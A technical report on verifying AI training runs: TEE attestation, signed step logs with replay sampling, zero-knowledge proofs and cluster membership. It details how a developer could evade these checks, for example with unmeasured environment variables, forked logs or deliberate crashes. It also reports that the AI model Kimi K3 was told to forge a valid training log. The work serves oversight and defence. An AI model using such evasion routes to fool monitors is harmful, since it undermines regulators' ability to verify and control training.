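PAL\*M needs the main processor because an H100 doesn't report which job it runs. In *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (2023), Vaswani, Volos and colleagues tried to make the accelerator's own hardware report this. The researchers, mostly from Microsoft, worked with the British chip company Graphcore to add experimental security hardware to its GC200 processor. The added hardware took up less than 1% of the chip.

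In Graphcore's design, the developer compiles the entire training job and produces a manifest containing the hash of the compiled program. A root of trust on the accelerator board signs a report that covers the manifest, the chip's settings, and the certificates of everyone taking part. The compiler schedules every calculation and data transfer before the job starts, so the compiled program determines the whole computation. On a GPU, the driver and other software on the main processor direct the work as it runs, so a verifier has to trust them as well. The Graphcore report could therefore identify a job even on a server whose main processor had no TEE.

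It is weaker on data. Each data provider encrypts its own records and releases the key only after checking the report, which lists who supplies each input stream. This works for a hospital lending records to a company it doesn't trust. A developer that supplies its own training data would only be vouching for itself, so a reviewer would also need a hash of the data or an independent party to hold it.

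In the prototype, the chip's start-up code was supposed to hash the program after decrypting it and compare the result with the manifest, but Vaswani and colleagues hadn't implemented that step. They also hadn't implemented secure restarts from saved weights, and their software supported only one chip. In tests on small image classifiers, the protection added 3% to the training time of the largest model and 58% to that of the smallest, mostly because of one-off set-up time. The researchers wrote that significant work remained before the system could be used in production.

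### A setting outside the measurement

Suppose the approved training script has a switch that turns off a data filter. If the switch is in the hashed configuration file, the reviewer will see any change. If the script instead reads the switch from an unhashed environment variable (a named value that the operating system passes to a program), every hash could match while the filter is off.

The security firm Trail of Bits found a gap of this kind in a system that Meta built to summarise WhatsApp messages. The system runs a language model in AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs, and the user's phone checks an attestation before sending any messages. As with a training run, the company that operates the machines also wrote the software, and the evidence has to be reliable even if the company's own staff try to fake it. Trail of Bits, which Meta hired for the audit, spent 12 engineer-weeks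 on the system in February 2025 and found 28 issues, eight of which it rated high severity (Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*).

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the virtual machine loaded environment variable files after the hardware had measured it. A malicious insider could have set LD_PRELOAD, a variable that makes Linux load a chosen library into a program as it starts. The insider's code would then have run inside the protected machine, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now restricts the characters these variables can contain and rejects dangerous variables.

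The measurement also left out the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The operator could have supplied false tables that gave fake devices access to protected memory. For WhatsApp, the danger was that someone could read messages. Write access to memory would be worse in a training run, because a developer could replace data after the virtual machine had hashed it. Meta fixed the flaw with a custom bootloader that checks the tables, so that tampering changes the measurement.

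The link to the GPU was also missing. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, the auditors initially found no security checks on the NVIDIA GPUs, so a valid report from the virtual machine would have given no useful information about the chip doing most of the computation. Hess and colleagues recommended another review once the GPU attestation was complete.

A value in a signed report can be unreliable if the component that supplied it was compromised. WhatsApp's software used to accept the security patch level that AMD's firmware reported for itself, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could have reported a false level. The software now checks the level against a certificate signed by AMD.

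Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues before launch, partly resolved four, and left eight low-severity or informational ones open. Trail of Bits concluded that anything a TEE loads should be either measured or treated as potentially hostile. It also thought that deliberately feeding the system bad inputs would have caught many of the problems. A reviewer of a training plan could do this in a trial run by changing each file and setting in turn and checking that the signed statement changes or the job doesn't start.

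### A correct hash of code that nobody has read

If nobody has read the registered code, attestation would still pass even if the training program mixed in a hidden dataset, or if the measuring program skipped the hashing and always returned the expected value.

Reading the source code isn't enough, because the developer could show the reviewer clean source and register an image built from something else. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical image, byte for byte, so the reviewer can compile it and compare hashes. Vaswani and colleagues rely on this in their design, where parties who distrust each other read the training script, compile it on their own machines, and confirm that they all get the same program.

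Rebuilding an image from source is harder for a whole virtual machine, which includes an operating system and libraries. Meta planned to publish the images for its WhatsApp service, but Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not rebuild them from public source. They recommended publishing as much of the source as possible and making the builds reproducible one component at a time. In the meantime, a regulator could send someone to watch the build on a clean machine and record the hash, which is less convenient than a reproducible build but would probably be enough.

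A 90-day run will also need bug fixes, and each fix produces a new image with a new hash. Without a procedure for this, the developer must either leave 16,384 GPUs idle while the reviewer checks the fix or run unregistered code. Hess and colleagues suggested having an independent reviewer examine and publicly vouch for urgent changes that Meta couldn't publish immediately. The same arrangement could work here.

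Someone also has to keep the list of approved hashes where neither side can secretly edit it. For WhatsApp, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare maintains a log of signed TEE images and hashes of the model's prompts, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), from a second audit of the service. A regulator could use a similar append-only log for training plans.

### Data that match the hash but not the description

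Suppose the plan describes the dataset as licensed news articles, but the dataset also contains a large collection of private messages. If the developer registers the hash of the whole dataset, every later check against that hash will pass, so someone has to examine the data before approval.

PAL\*M's attribute-distribution statement helps when the developer can't hand the data over. An approved program computes statistics inside the virtual machine, and the signed result covers the statistics and the dataset's hash. The reviewer could, for example, learn the distribution of word lengths without seeing the text. Those statistics would reveal a dataset full of protein sequences but would hardly distinguish licensed articles from pirated ones. For questions that software can't settle, such as whether data is licensed, Asokan proposes certificates from a trusted human or institutional certifier,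 which the verifier would check together with the attestations.

An auditor could also read a random sample of the records. If 0.1% of the records are forbidden, a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one. The auditor should choose the records after the developer registers the hash, so that the developer can't prepare a clean sample. A Merkle tree would let the auditor check that each record belongs to the registered dataset. Sampling works less well if the forbidden material is rare or looks harmless.

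### Registering and checking the invented run

If PAL\*M's method could be extended to all 2,048 servers, the comparison for the invented run might look like this:

| Item | What the developer registers at approval | What the reviewer compares afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The image's hash and the source code it came from | The launch hash in every server's statement |
| GPUs | Firmware versions, with confidential mode on | The GPU reports inside those statements |
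| Configuration | The hash of a file that sets 777,600 steps, the batch size and the random seed | The configuration hash in the statements |
| Architecture and tokeniser | A hash of each | The same hashes in the statements |
| Data | The number of records, an ordinary hash and a multiset hash | The product of the servers' partial hashes |
| Model | A declaration that training starts from random weights | The hashes of the saved and final weights |

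With one record per GPU per step, the dataset would have 777,600 × 16,384 ≈ 12.7 billion records. Computing the multiset hash for registration would take one processor core about a year, or 32 cores about 11 days. Registering a separate hash for each day's share of the data would also be wise, because a reviewer who found a mismatch could then narrow the problem to about 142 million records instead of all 12.7 billion.

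A 90-day job will stop and resume from saved weights many times. PAL\*M's optimisation statement includes a hash of the starting weights, but its training statement doesn't. Each segment of the run would need a statement with hashes of the weights it loaded and saved, so that the reviewer could check that it started from the weights the previous segment had saved. Without this check, the developer could bring in a model trained elsewhere, on other data, and finish it under the approved plan.

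When the developer releases the model, the reviewer can hash the released weights and compare the result with the final statement. If the developer fine-tuned or compressed the model before release, the hashes will differ, and an optimisation statement would have to connect the two versions. The configuration hash shows that the file specified 777,600 steps, but proving that the program completed that many requires a trustworthy count.

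## Step counts: a signed record of a training run

A program that loaded the approved configuration file could still have stopped after 500,000 steps, or the developer could have trained the finished weights for 100,000 more steps in another job. To find out how many steps the run took, the reviewer needs a definition of a step that covers edge cases and a way to test the developer's record of the steps.

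### What counts as a step

In each training step, every GPU takes its share of the batch and calculates the gradient, which describes how each weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The GPUs combine their gradients, and a rule called the optimiser uses the result to update the weights. The optimiser also keeps running averages from earlier steps, known as its state. Each step ends with one weight update, so the step count is the number of weight updates.

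The updates would be easy to count if training ran straight through. Suppose a server fails at step 300,450 and the developer last saved the weights at step 300,000. The developer reloads them and repeats 450 steps. The final model is 777,600 updates away from its starting weights, but the GPUs have performed 778,050. Abandoned branches increase the difference. If the model's errors jump at step 400,000, the developer may go back to step 370,000 and continue with different settings, which discards 30,000 updates, or about three and a half days of work by the whole cluster.

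The reviewer needs two numbers. The lineage count is the number of updates on the unbroken path from the registered starting weights to the final weights. The executed count is the number of updates the chips performed for the run, including those the developer discarded. The lineage count matters for a rule about which data shaped the model, and the executed count matters for a rule about total compute. If a plan specifies only "777,600 steps", the developer can choose afterwards which count that means.

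Large batches also complicate the count. If a GPU's share of the batch doesn't fit in its memory, the GPU processes it in pieces, adds up the gradients and updates the weights once at the end. This is called gradient accumulation. With four pieces per update, a monitor that counted passes through the model would report 3,110,400 steps for the invented run.

Even a correct step count is a poor measure of compute if steps differ in size. If the developer doubled the batch for the second half of the run, the count would still be 777,600, but total compute would rise by half, to about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the run would take about 45 days longer. Each entry in the record therefore needs the number of tokens in the batch as well as the step number. An operation count from the chip itself would be a useful cross-check.

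### An append-only log with a counter

An append-only log, with its chain of hashes, suits this job. Each weight update gets an entry with its step number, its token count, and hashes of the batch and of the weights before and after. A restart gets its own entry, which identifies the saved weights that the program loaded. One 32-byte hash per step takes up very little space:

777,600 × 32 bytes ≈ 25 MB.

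One hash per GPU per step would let the reviewer trace a bad step to a particular chip, and takes more:

777,600 × 16,384 × 32 bytes ≈ 408 GB.

A real entry would hold several hashes, but a few terabytes is still a small amount of storage for a cluster of this size.

The chain stops the developer from rewriting entries covered by a hash the reviewer already holds, but the developer can still fork the log. For example, at step 500,000 it could copy the log and the signing program's full state, run two different continuations, and later show the reviewer whichever looks better. Both would be valid chains. The developer could also leave off the last 100,000 entries, and the shorter log would pass every check.

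A monotonic counter makes it harder to roll back the signing program or shorten the log. The counter is a number in protected hardware that software can increase but never reduce, and cutting the power does not reset it. The signing program raises the counter before it signs each entry and writes the new value into the entry. If the developer restores a copy of the program from step 500,000, the hardware counter will be ahead of the value in the copy, so the program can detect the rollback and stop. To catch a shortened log, the reviewer asks for a signed reading of the counter at the end and compares it with the last entry. Depositing the latest hash every day gives some of the same protection without special hardware, but the developer could still fork up to a day's work.

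The counter keeps rising after a restart, while the step number goes back. In the example of the failed server, entries 1 to 300,450 record steps, entry 300,451 records the restart, and entry 300,452 records step 300,001 for the second time. The last step, 777,600, is in entry 778,051. Its step number is the lineage count, and the number of step entries, 778,050, is the executed count.

Neither the chain nor the counter reveals whether an entry was false when the program wrote it, or whether the developer did a separate run and never recorded it.

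### What Training Witnesses records

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a log they built for language-model training and a way to test its entries. They wanted to let researchers trust each other's published results without repeating the training, and set up a public leaderboard for certified runs. Their problem is close to the reviewer's, because they assume that the trainer may lie and controls its own scripts, data, memory and storage.

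Each run has its own nonce. The first record contains the nonce and hashes of the starting weights, the optimiser state and the update function. The update function is the compiled program that performs one step on the accelerator. The system extracts it with the export tools of PyTorch or JAX, two machine-learning frameworks. It also measures the function's size, because a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it. In the researchers' example code, the function covers everything up to and including the weight update, so one record stands for one update.

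For each step, the log then receives:

1. a sketch of the weights (a compressed fingerprint), a hash of the optimiser state and hashes of the batch, all from before the update
2. a new sketch of the weights and a new hash of the optimiser state, from after the update
3. a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the nonce, the previous record and the entries just made
4. the result of a replay, if that number falls below a threshold (0.01 in the tests)
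5. a full hash of the weights and a few sampled values, if the developer wants to release this version.

In a replay, the software reruns the registered update function on the same inputs. It compares the resulting sketch and the whole optimiser state with the committed ones, and checks one randomly chosen weight exactly. The trainer can't cheat only on steps that won't be replayed, because the number that determines which steps are replayed depends on entries the trainer has already committed to. Each signing key expires after one record, so a developer who obtained the current key could not re-sign earlier entries.

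The system also checks that the weights after each step match the weights before the next. This is the most useful check for a step count. If the developer made an extra update between steps 300,000 and 300,001, the weights would no longer match and the chain would break there.

Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns and hashes the result, called a sketch. Many different sets of weights share a sketch, but small edits are detectable. If the sketch has 41 columns, for example, changing between 1 and 41 weights in any one row always changes it.

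### How many steps to replay

Suppose the log of the invented run contains *k* false steps, and each step has a probability *p* of being replayed. The chance of catching at least one false step is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, the formula gives 63% for 1,000 false steps and 99.3% for 5,000.

| False steps in the log | p = 0.001 (about 778 replays) | p = 0.01 (about 7,776 replays) | p = 0.1 (about 77,760 replays) |
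|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the whole cluster redid each chosen step in 10 seconds, the replays would take about 2.2 hours at p = 0.001 and 21.6 hours at p = 0.01. The lower rate is probably enough to protect a total-compute figure, since 5,000 steps are only 0.64% of the run. It protects the data less well, because the invented run reads 16.4 million records in 1,000 steps, and a developer would have a 37% chance of feeding in that much forbidden text unnoticed.

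The formula makes four assumptions, any of which can fail: the draws are independent, the developer can't predict or influence them, the developer gets only one attempt, and a replay always exposes a false step.

Liu and Sharma accept only one run per nonce and reject any run that aborts, so that a developer can't repeat a dishonest run until the draws miss every false step. They estimate that a developer would need about 100 full runs to succeed this way at p = 0.01. The rule matters more than that estimate suggests, because the number of runs depends on how many steps are false. With 100 false steps, a run passes 37% of the time, so a developer would need about three attempts.

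It is also hard to apply to a 90-day job on 16,384 GPUs, which will certainly crash. The reviewer could treat each stretch between crashes as a separate run, with a new nonce and with starting weights that match a hash in the previous log. But a developer could then deliberately crash the run whenever the draw picked a false step for replay. To prevent this, the reviewer would need to receive the entries as the program writes them, and to treat any crash with a replay outstanding as a failed check until the developer completed the replay.

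The assumption that a replay exposes every false step is weakest when the developer changes weights without altering the sketch or the optimiser state. The replay then relies on the one weight it checks exactly. If the developer has altered a fraction *f* of the weights, the chance of catching that step falls to p × f. For 42 altered weights out of 2 billion, the chance is practically zero. Training on an undeclared batch would normally change the optimiser state too, which brings the chance back to *p* unless the developer puts the old state back.

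Liu and Sharma tested the weakness by attacking a 100-million-parameter model, trying to change its output on chosen text without changing the sketch or the model's ordinary behaviour. The sketch detected every altered model they plotted. When they kept the sketch close to the original, they could change the output only so far before the model got worse on ordinary text. They also substituted, added and removed training text, and with 1% of steps replayed, detection rates closely matched those their theory predicted. The results are encouraging, but they come from the designers' own attacks.

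Honest runs can also contain false steps, because chips sometimes make arithmetic errors without reporting them. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites about one such error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the invented run's 35.4 million GPU-hours would produce about 350 to 3,500 errors. If each one spoiled a different step, an honest developer would have a 30% to 97% chance of failing at least one replay, even at p = 0.001. A reviewer therefore can't sensibly reject a run for a single mismatch. It could ask for a rerun of the step on other chips and look for a pattern, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider distinguishing random errors from disguised cheating an unsolved problem.

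### Cost and scale

Training Witnesses reports tests on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters, using one or two GPUs. Liu and Sharma trained a 1.03-billion-parameter model with a full copy on each of two GPUs, and a 2.02-billion-parameter model split between two. For the larger model, with 1% of steps replayed, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. In a short run of a 100-million-parameter model, the training loss was identical to the last bit with and without the system. On the invented run, a 19% slowdown would add 17 days, or require about 3,100 more GPUs to finish on time.

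Most of the extra time goes on copying the optimiser state out of the GPU in case of a replay, and on writing the log. Splitting a model across GPUs reduces the delay from copying, because some of it happens while the GPUs are already waiting for each other. That might help on a big cluster, but results from two GPUs may not hold for 16,384, where a replay would need every server to reconstruct the same step together.

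The log can also grow much larger than one hash per step, because the system records a hash for nearly every token position in the training data so that a verifier can search for particular passages later. The invented run reads about 13 trillion tokens, so these hashes would take up roughly 100 TB at eight bytes each. The verifier can check the log as it arrives without storing it all, and the memory it needs doesn't grow with the log. A reviewer who only wanted to count steps could leave the passage hashes out.

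### The program that writes the log

The log can be trusted only if the program that signs it, called the attestor, can be trusted, and the attestor runs on the trainer's machine. The formal proof in *Training Witnesses* assumes that the attestor has strong cryptographic protection, for example from a zkVM, which is software that produces a mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. For speed, Liu and Sharma tested a different version, which hides its keys and logic in code made deliberately hard to analyse. They assume that the trainer can't forge, extract or modify it.

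The trainer's Python code also runs in the same interpreter as parts of the attestor, and the researchers describe their defence against tampering within that interpreter as best-effort. They did not commission a professional security audit, but they gave the software to Kimi K3, an AI model, and told it to produce a valid log that left out some training data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. A developer with a team of engineers and a 90-day run to disguise would be a much harder test.

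Hardware could replace the obfuscation. If the attestor ran in a confidential virtual machine, the launch hash would identify it and the developer couldn't read its keys from memory. The GPUs would also have to be in confidential computing mode, because the replay runs on the trainer's own accelerators, and someone who controlled them could return whatever result would match the log.

### Recomputing an ordinary GPU's work

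Many GPUs have no confidential mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the trusted part on the server's main processor, in a TEE such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and uses an ordinary GPU for the heavy arithmetic. The goal is to prove that a company trained a model with differential privacy, which limits what the model can reveal about any one person by capping each record's influence and adding random noise at every step. The noise makes the model worse, so a company has a reason to skip it and falsely claim to have added it.

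The TEE holds the master copy of the trainable weights and the optimiser state. At each step, the GPU computes the gradient for the batch that the TEE has specified and sends it back. The TEE waits until it has received the gradient before drawing a random number to decide whether to recompute it. It then adds the noise and updates the weights. The TEE can queue the recomputation so that training continues, but it issues no certificate until it has finished every check in the queue.

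The TEE performs every update to the master copy, so it can count the updates directly instead of trusting entries from the developer's program. The random checks then only need to establish whether the gradients were genuine.

The TEE's result rarely equals the GPU's exactly, because the two chips add and round numbers in different orders. The TEE must tolerate small differences, and an attacker who controls the GPU could use that tolerance to push the model slightly in the same direction at every step. To limit this, the TEE adds up the differences on checked steps and stops the run if the total passes a limit. If one difference is unusually large, the TEE repeats the calculation at higher precision before accepting or rejecting the step. The limits depend on the GPU, processor and software, so changing the hardware requires recalibrating them.

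For larger deviations, the detection formula is the same as for replay. At p = 0.1, Ge and colleagues' main setting, 50 false steps would be caught with 99.5% probability. They tolerate fewer than 50 because attacks of that size improved the model in their experiments by less than one percentage point on most tasks, and by 2.3 at most. They don't claim that every small attack is harmless, and a reviewer worried about a few batches of forbidden data shouldn't assume so.

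On the language-model tasks, the system took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary GPU training with differential privacy. Training entirely inside the processor's TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. But the language models were small, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2-medium, and the researchers fine-tuned them with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Training a large model from scratch would require the TEE to hold and update all the weights.

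Recomputation would also have to be much rarer. If each of the invented run's 2,048 servers could do 10¹³ operations per second on its main processors, together they would need about 54 minutes to recompute one step. At p = 0.1 the checks would take almost eight years, but at p = 0.001 they would take about 29 days, which could fit in the background of a 90-day run.

Ge and colleagues also have the TEE store a failure flag after a failed check so that it can't later issue a certificate, but they note that this needs storage protected against rollback. Without a monotonic counter or something similar, the operator could restore the TEE from a copy made before the failed check and try again.

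### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A developer could instead send the reviewer a mathematical proof that it performed the steps correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the general technique, verifiable computing, in which checking the proof usually takes much less computing than repeating the work. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could prove that it followed the plan without revealing its data or weights. The proof's security comes from cryptography, so it holds even if the developer controls the chip.

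The difficulty is how much computation the proof takes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues review the existing systems. One can prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. Another can prove one LoRA fine-tuning step on a model of the same size in about 250 seconds. An earlier system can prove full training for image models with tens of millions of parameters. The review cites an estimate that proofs of this kind would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. The existing systems also convert the model's arithmetic to exact whole numbers, while GPUs round at almost every operation, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU did.

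Their own proposal for frontier runs combines proofs with sampling. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the starting weights, the dataset and a private description of one training step. During training, each GPU hashes six intermediate results per model layer at every step and adds the hashes to a hash chain. An auditor's device on the network cables separately hashes the traffic between servers. The auditor later picks a step and some entries in that step's calculations. The developer reruns that part and produces a proof that the chosen entries follow from the committed data, weights and description, including the GPU's actual rounding. If the auditor checks 4,605 random entries, an error affecting 1% of a result has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of going undetected.

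Each proof also carries forward a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

The proof is valid only if the total stays below the plan's limit, and a step counter can work the same way. Extra steps should show up in the network traffic, because servers that share a training run must exchange data at every step. The auditor compares the number of exchanges with the number of entries in the chain. The entries must include repeated and abandoned steps, because the device would count those too.

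The scheme therefore needs a trusted observer, the network device, but not a trusted accelerator. Without the network device, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never happened. The scheme also has a version that uses an attested network card, which is easier to install but again requires a trusted chip.

They estimate the costs for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 GPUs, which makes it a good match for the invented run. The GPUs must give identical results when they repeat a calculation, and enforcing this slowed a 7-billion-parameter test model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. The hashing would add perhaps another 0.5% to 1.5%. A proof of a full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost around $14,000, while a proof of one operation would take 20 seconds and cost $12. Checking 10,000 single operations,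 a few hundred larger pieces and 10 full steps would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Fully proving one in every 1,000 steps of the invented run would cost about $11 million.

Most of these figures are estimates, apart from the slowdown from repeatable arithmetic. The design doesn't yet cover traffic between GPUs inside a server, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype is possible within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. They list 13 open problems and consider the riskiest to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that yields the gradient, for a full language model with the GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has yet done this.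 Their first target is a model with one million parameters, and they expect to have to redesign the protocol if that fails.

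## Cluster membership: which chips took part

Even a perfect log of 777,600 steps doesn't show which chips performed them. The approved plan specifies 16,384 individual GPUs in 2,048 servers, but the developer might have used others. The reviewer needs the cluster membership list to check.

Each entry in the list of chips needs an identity that the chip's maker has certified, a start time, an end time and a job identifier. Without the times, a GPU that worked for one day would look the same as one that worked for 90, and the reviewer couldn't use the list to check total compute. Without the job identifier, the list would only show what hardware the developer has.

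A GPU's signed report already contains its identity, but it has no field for a job. Whoever requests the report chooses the nonce, though, so the reviewer could build the job into it:

nonce = hash(hash of the approved plan, reviewer's random number, server number)

The GPU's signature over this nonce shows that somebody requested the report for this run, but not that the GPU then did any work on the run. Evidence of that has to come from the confidential virtual machine, which collects the GPU's report and then sends the GPU the work.

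### From one GPU to eight

NVIDIA's documents describe three ways to attach GPUs to a confidential virtual machine:

| Configuration | Generation | Traffic between GPUs | GPUs per virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPU | Hopper and Blackwell | None | 1 |
| Protected PCIe | Hopper | Unencrypted | 8, with four switches |
| Multiple GPUs | Blackwell | Encrypted | Up to 8 |

The switches are separate chips that route data between GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection inside a server. NVIDIA says that in Protected PCIe mode, attestation measures the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. The GPU's optional list of switch connections could then help a reviewer confirm that eight reports came from one server. Protected PCIe mode encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the main processor, but not between GPUs. A developer with physical access to its own server could in principle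 tap or alter the unencrypted traffic, though this would be difficult on a working circuit board.

The Hopper mode is also poorly suited to long jobs. NVIDIA (2025) warns that the mode can't replace its encryption keys during a session, and that an application will crash if it uses up the one-time values the encryption needs. Operators then have to restart the virtual machine, which means a new set of attestation reports in the middle of the run.

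NVIDIA's release notes of August 2025 already included an eight-GPU confidential computing mode for Hopper, but some policy papers still describe GPU confidential computing as limited to one GPU. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, says that current implementations do not yet support workloads on several GPUs, citing an earlier paper.

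Blackwell's history probably explains some of the confusion. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but that month's release notes listed a temporary limit of one Blackwell GPU per virtual machine. A user later confirmed in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. NVIDIA now says that its HGX B200 and B300 server boards support up to eight GPUs in this way. The clearest independent evidence is in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, for which Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran both inference and training on eight B200s in confidential mode.

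Ansari's larger point still holds after the correction. He argues that the technology can't attest a full frontier training run until the protection covers a whole cluster. The hypothetical run would consist of 2,048 protected groups of eight GPUs, and something else would have to connect them.

### What the encryption costs

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits if the performance overhead looks low, but their test design is careful. They used one server with eight B200s and ran each workload twice on the same disks and GPUs, once in a protected virtual machine with confidential mode on and once with neither. They also rebooted between runs, because earlier programs could leave a GPU in a state that slowed the next one. Before they began rebooting, one test measured a 16% overhead for a workload whose true overhead was 2%.

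For inference, which means running a finished model, a well-configured system lost about 1 to 3% of its speed in confidential mode. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, ran about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Poorly configured systems lost far more, such as 34 to 39% with standard serving software on a single GPU, because confidential mode made the GPU wait at every step while the software copied its output to the main processor. Moving that copy to a separate thread reduced the loss to under 1%. In NVIDIA's own tests, confidential inference ran at up to 98% of ordinary speed, which is consistent with these results.

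Training was slower:

| Model trained on eight GPUs | Ordinary step | Confidential step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

Asad and Grunseid report a training overhead of 10 to 13%, excluding the 8-bit result. They recommend 16-bit arithmetic for confidential training.

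The slowdown comes from the traffic between GPUs, all of which confidential mode encrypted. The arithmetic inside each GPU ran at its usual speed. To train the 41-billion-parameter model, the software split every layer across the eight chips. Many times in every step, the GPUs had to add their partial results together before continuing. In a mixture-of-experts model, GPUs also have to send data to whichever chip holds the relevant part of the model. When a model generates text, the GPUs exchange much less data for each word, and most of the delay can overlap with the time they spend waiting for memory.

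Asad and Grunseid measured the links directly and found that encryption reduced the bandwidth of transfers between GPUs by 11 to 18% and increased the time for a small write from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. The lost bandwidth can't explain all of the 24% increase in training step time they measured with 8-bit arithmetic, because an 18% loss would lengthen a step by only about 22% even if the step consisted entirely of transfers. The delay on small transfers probably accounts for some of the difference.

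A slowdown of 10 to 13% would add 9 to 12 days to the hypothetical run. But the benchmark used one server, and the hypothetical run also has to move data between 2,048 servers.

### Between servers

In ordinary clusters, GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the main processor. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential computing, so data for another server has to go from the GPU to the main processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and from there to the other GPU.

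This detour is slow. Asad and Grunseid found that the encrypted path between a GPU and the main processor carried about 10 GB per second at best, because only one processor core at a time does the encryption for each GPU. In another of their tests, it carried 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. If a GPU in the invented run sent 10 GB to other servers at every step, the transfer would take at least one of the step's ten seconds. They didn't measure traffic between servers, so the full slowdown from confidential training on a large cluster remains unknown.

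A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually remove the detour by letting a confidential virtual machine bring devices such as GPUs and network cards inside its protected area. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Asad and Grunseid note that this support was not yet shipping on the system they tested.

In the meantime, the virtual machines can encrypt their network traffic in software. Before exchanging keys, each would check the other's attestation report and reject any machine that wasn't running the approved image or wasn't on the approved list. The reviewer would have to read this checking code along with the rest of the image, but a developer could use the method on servers available today.

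NVIDIA has also begun to attest parts of the network. The glossary of its attestation documentation for network cards includes an attestation key, a root of trust and a public web service that supplies device certificates. A card can therefore presumably prove its identity much as a GPU does. The glossary also covers the compute trays and switch trays in a Grace-Blackwell rack. The approved list could include the network cards, so that the reviewer would notice a substitute. But a genuine card isn't evidence that the servers it connects are working on the same job.

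Support for whole racks seems to be further off. A conference abstract by Nertney and Gilson mentioned rack attestation for the Rubin generation, but NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list of hardware validated for confidential computing, includes only single GPUs and eight-GPU servers. An earlier version of the list requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. That rule helps the reviewer because each server then adds one virtual machine and eight GPUs to the membership list.

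### Admitting chips by key

If the chips encrypt everything they send one another, whoever controls the keys can decide which chips are able to join. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose to use this to fix a cluster's membership before a run starts. Their design gives each accelerator a guarantee processor, a separate and auditable chip that watches the accelerator and signs statements about its use. In the version that suits a reviewer best, the cluster forms in seven steps:

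1. The developer declares which devices will send data to which others, with an identifier for each device.
2. Each guarantee processor reads the declaration and lists the devices to which its accelerator must send data.
3. It asks an outside governance system for permission. The system returns an approval certificate and the recipients' public keys, and it can set limits on time or bandwidth.
4. The guarantee processor generates a random session key, with which it will encrypt everything the accelerator sends.
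5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and can check that they have approval to communicate with the sender.
7. They load the key and use it to decrypt the incoming data.

A chip outside the list never receives a session key, so it can't read the cluster's traffic. It also can't send the other chips anything they would accept, because the encryption method authenticates each message. The governance system has a record of every cluster that asked for permission and when it asked. In the alternative version, each guarantee processor looks up public keys in a local table, which avoids dependence on an outside service but leaves no outside record.

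If all 16,384 GPUs in the hypothetical run exchanged keys directly with one another, they would send about 268 million encrypted copies. Using one guarantee processor per server would reduce that to about 4.2 million, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that a central service could also reduce the work. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of its computing power, but judging by the Blackwell measurements, encryption could delay a training job by several times that percentage.

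The design saves effort by giving each sender a single key for all its recipients, but an attacker who compromised one chip would then hold the keys of every chip that sends to it. The attacker could read those chips' traffic or send false messages in their names. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally use its private key, which the attacker wouldn't have, to sign a hash of what it has sent. Some network switches add up data as it passes through them, and these would have to become members of the cluster because they can't add up data they can't decrypt.

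The keys also restrict only the channel they encrypt. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. A developer could therefore do part of the training on unlisted chips elsewhere, so the reviewer would still need the weight hashes that link one segment of the run to the next.

### Chip identity and location in Fleet Intelligence

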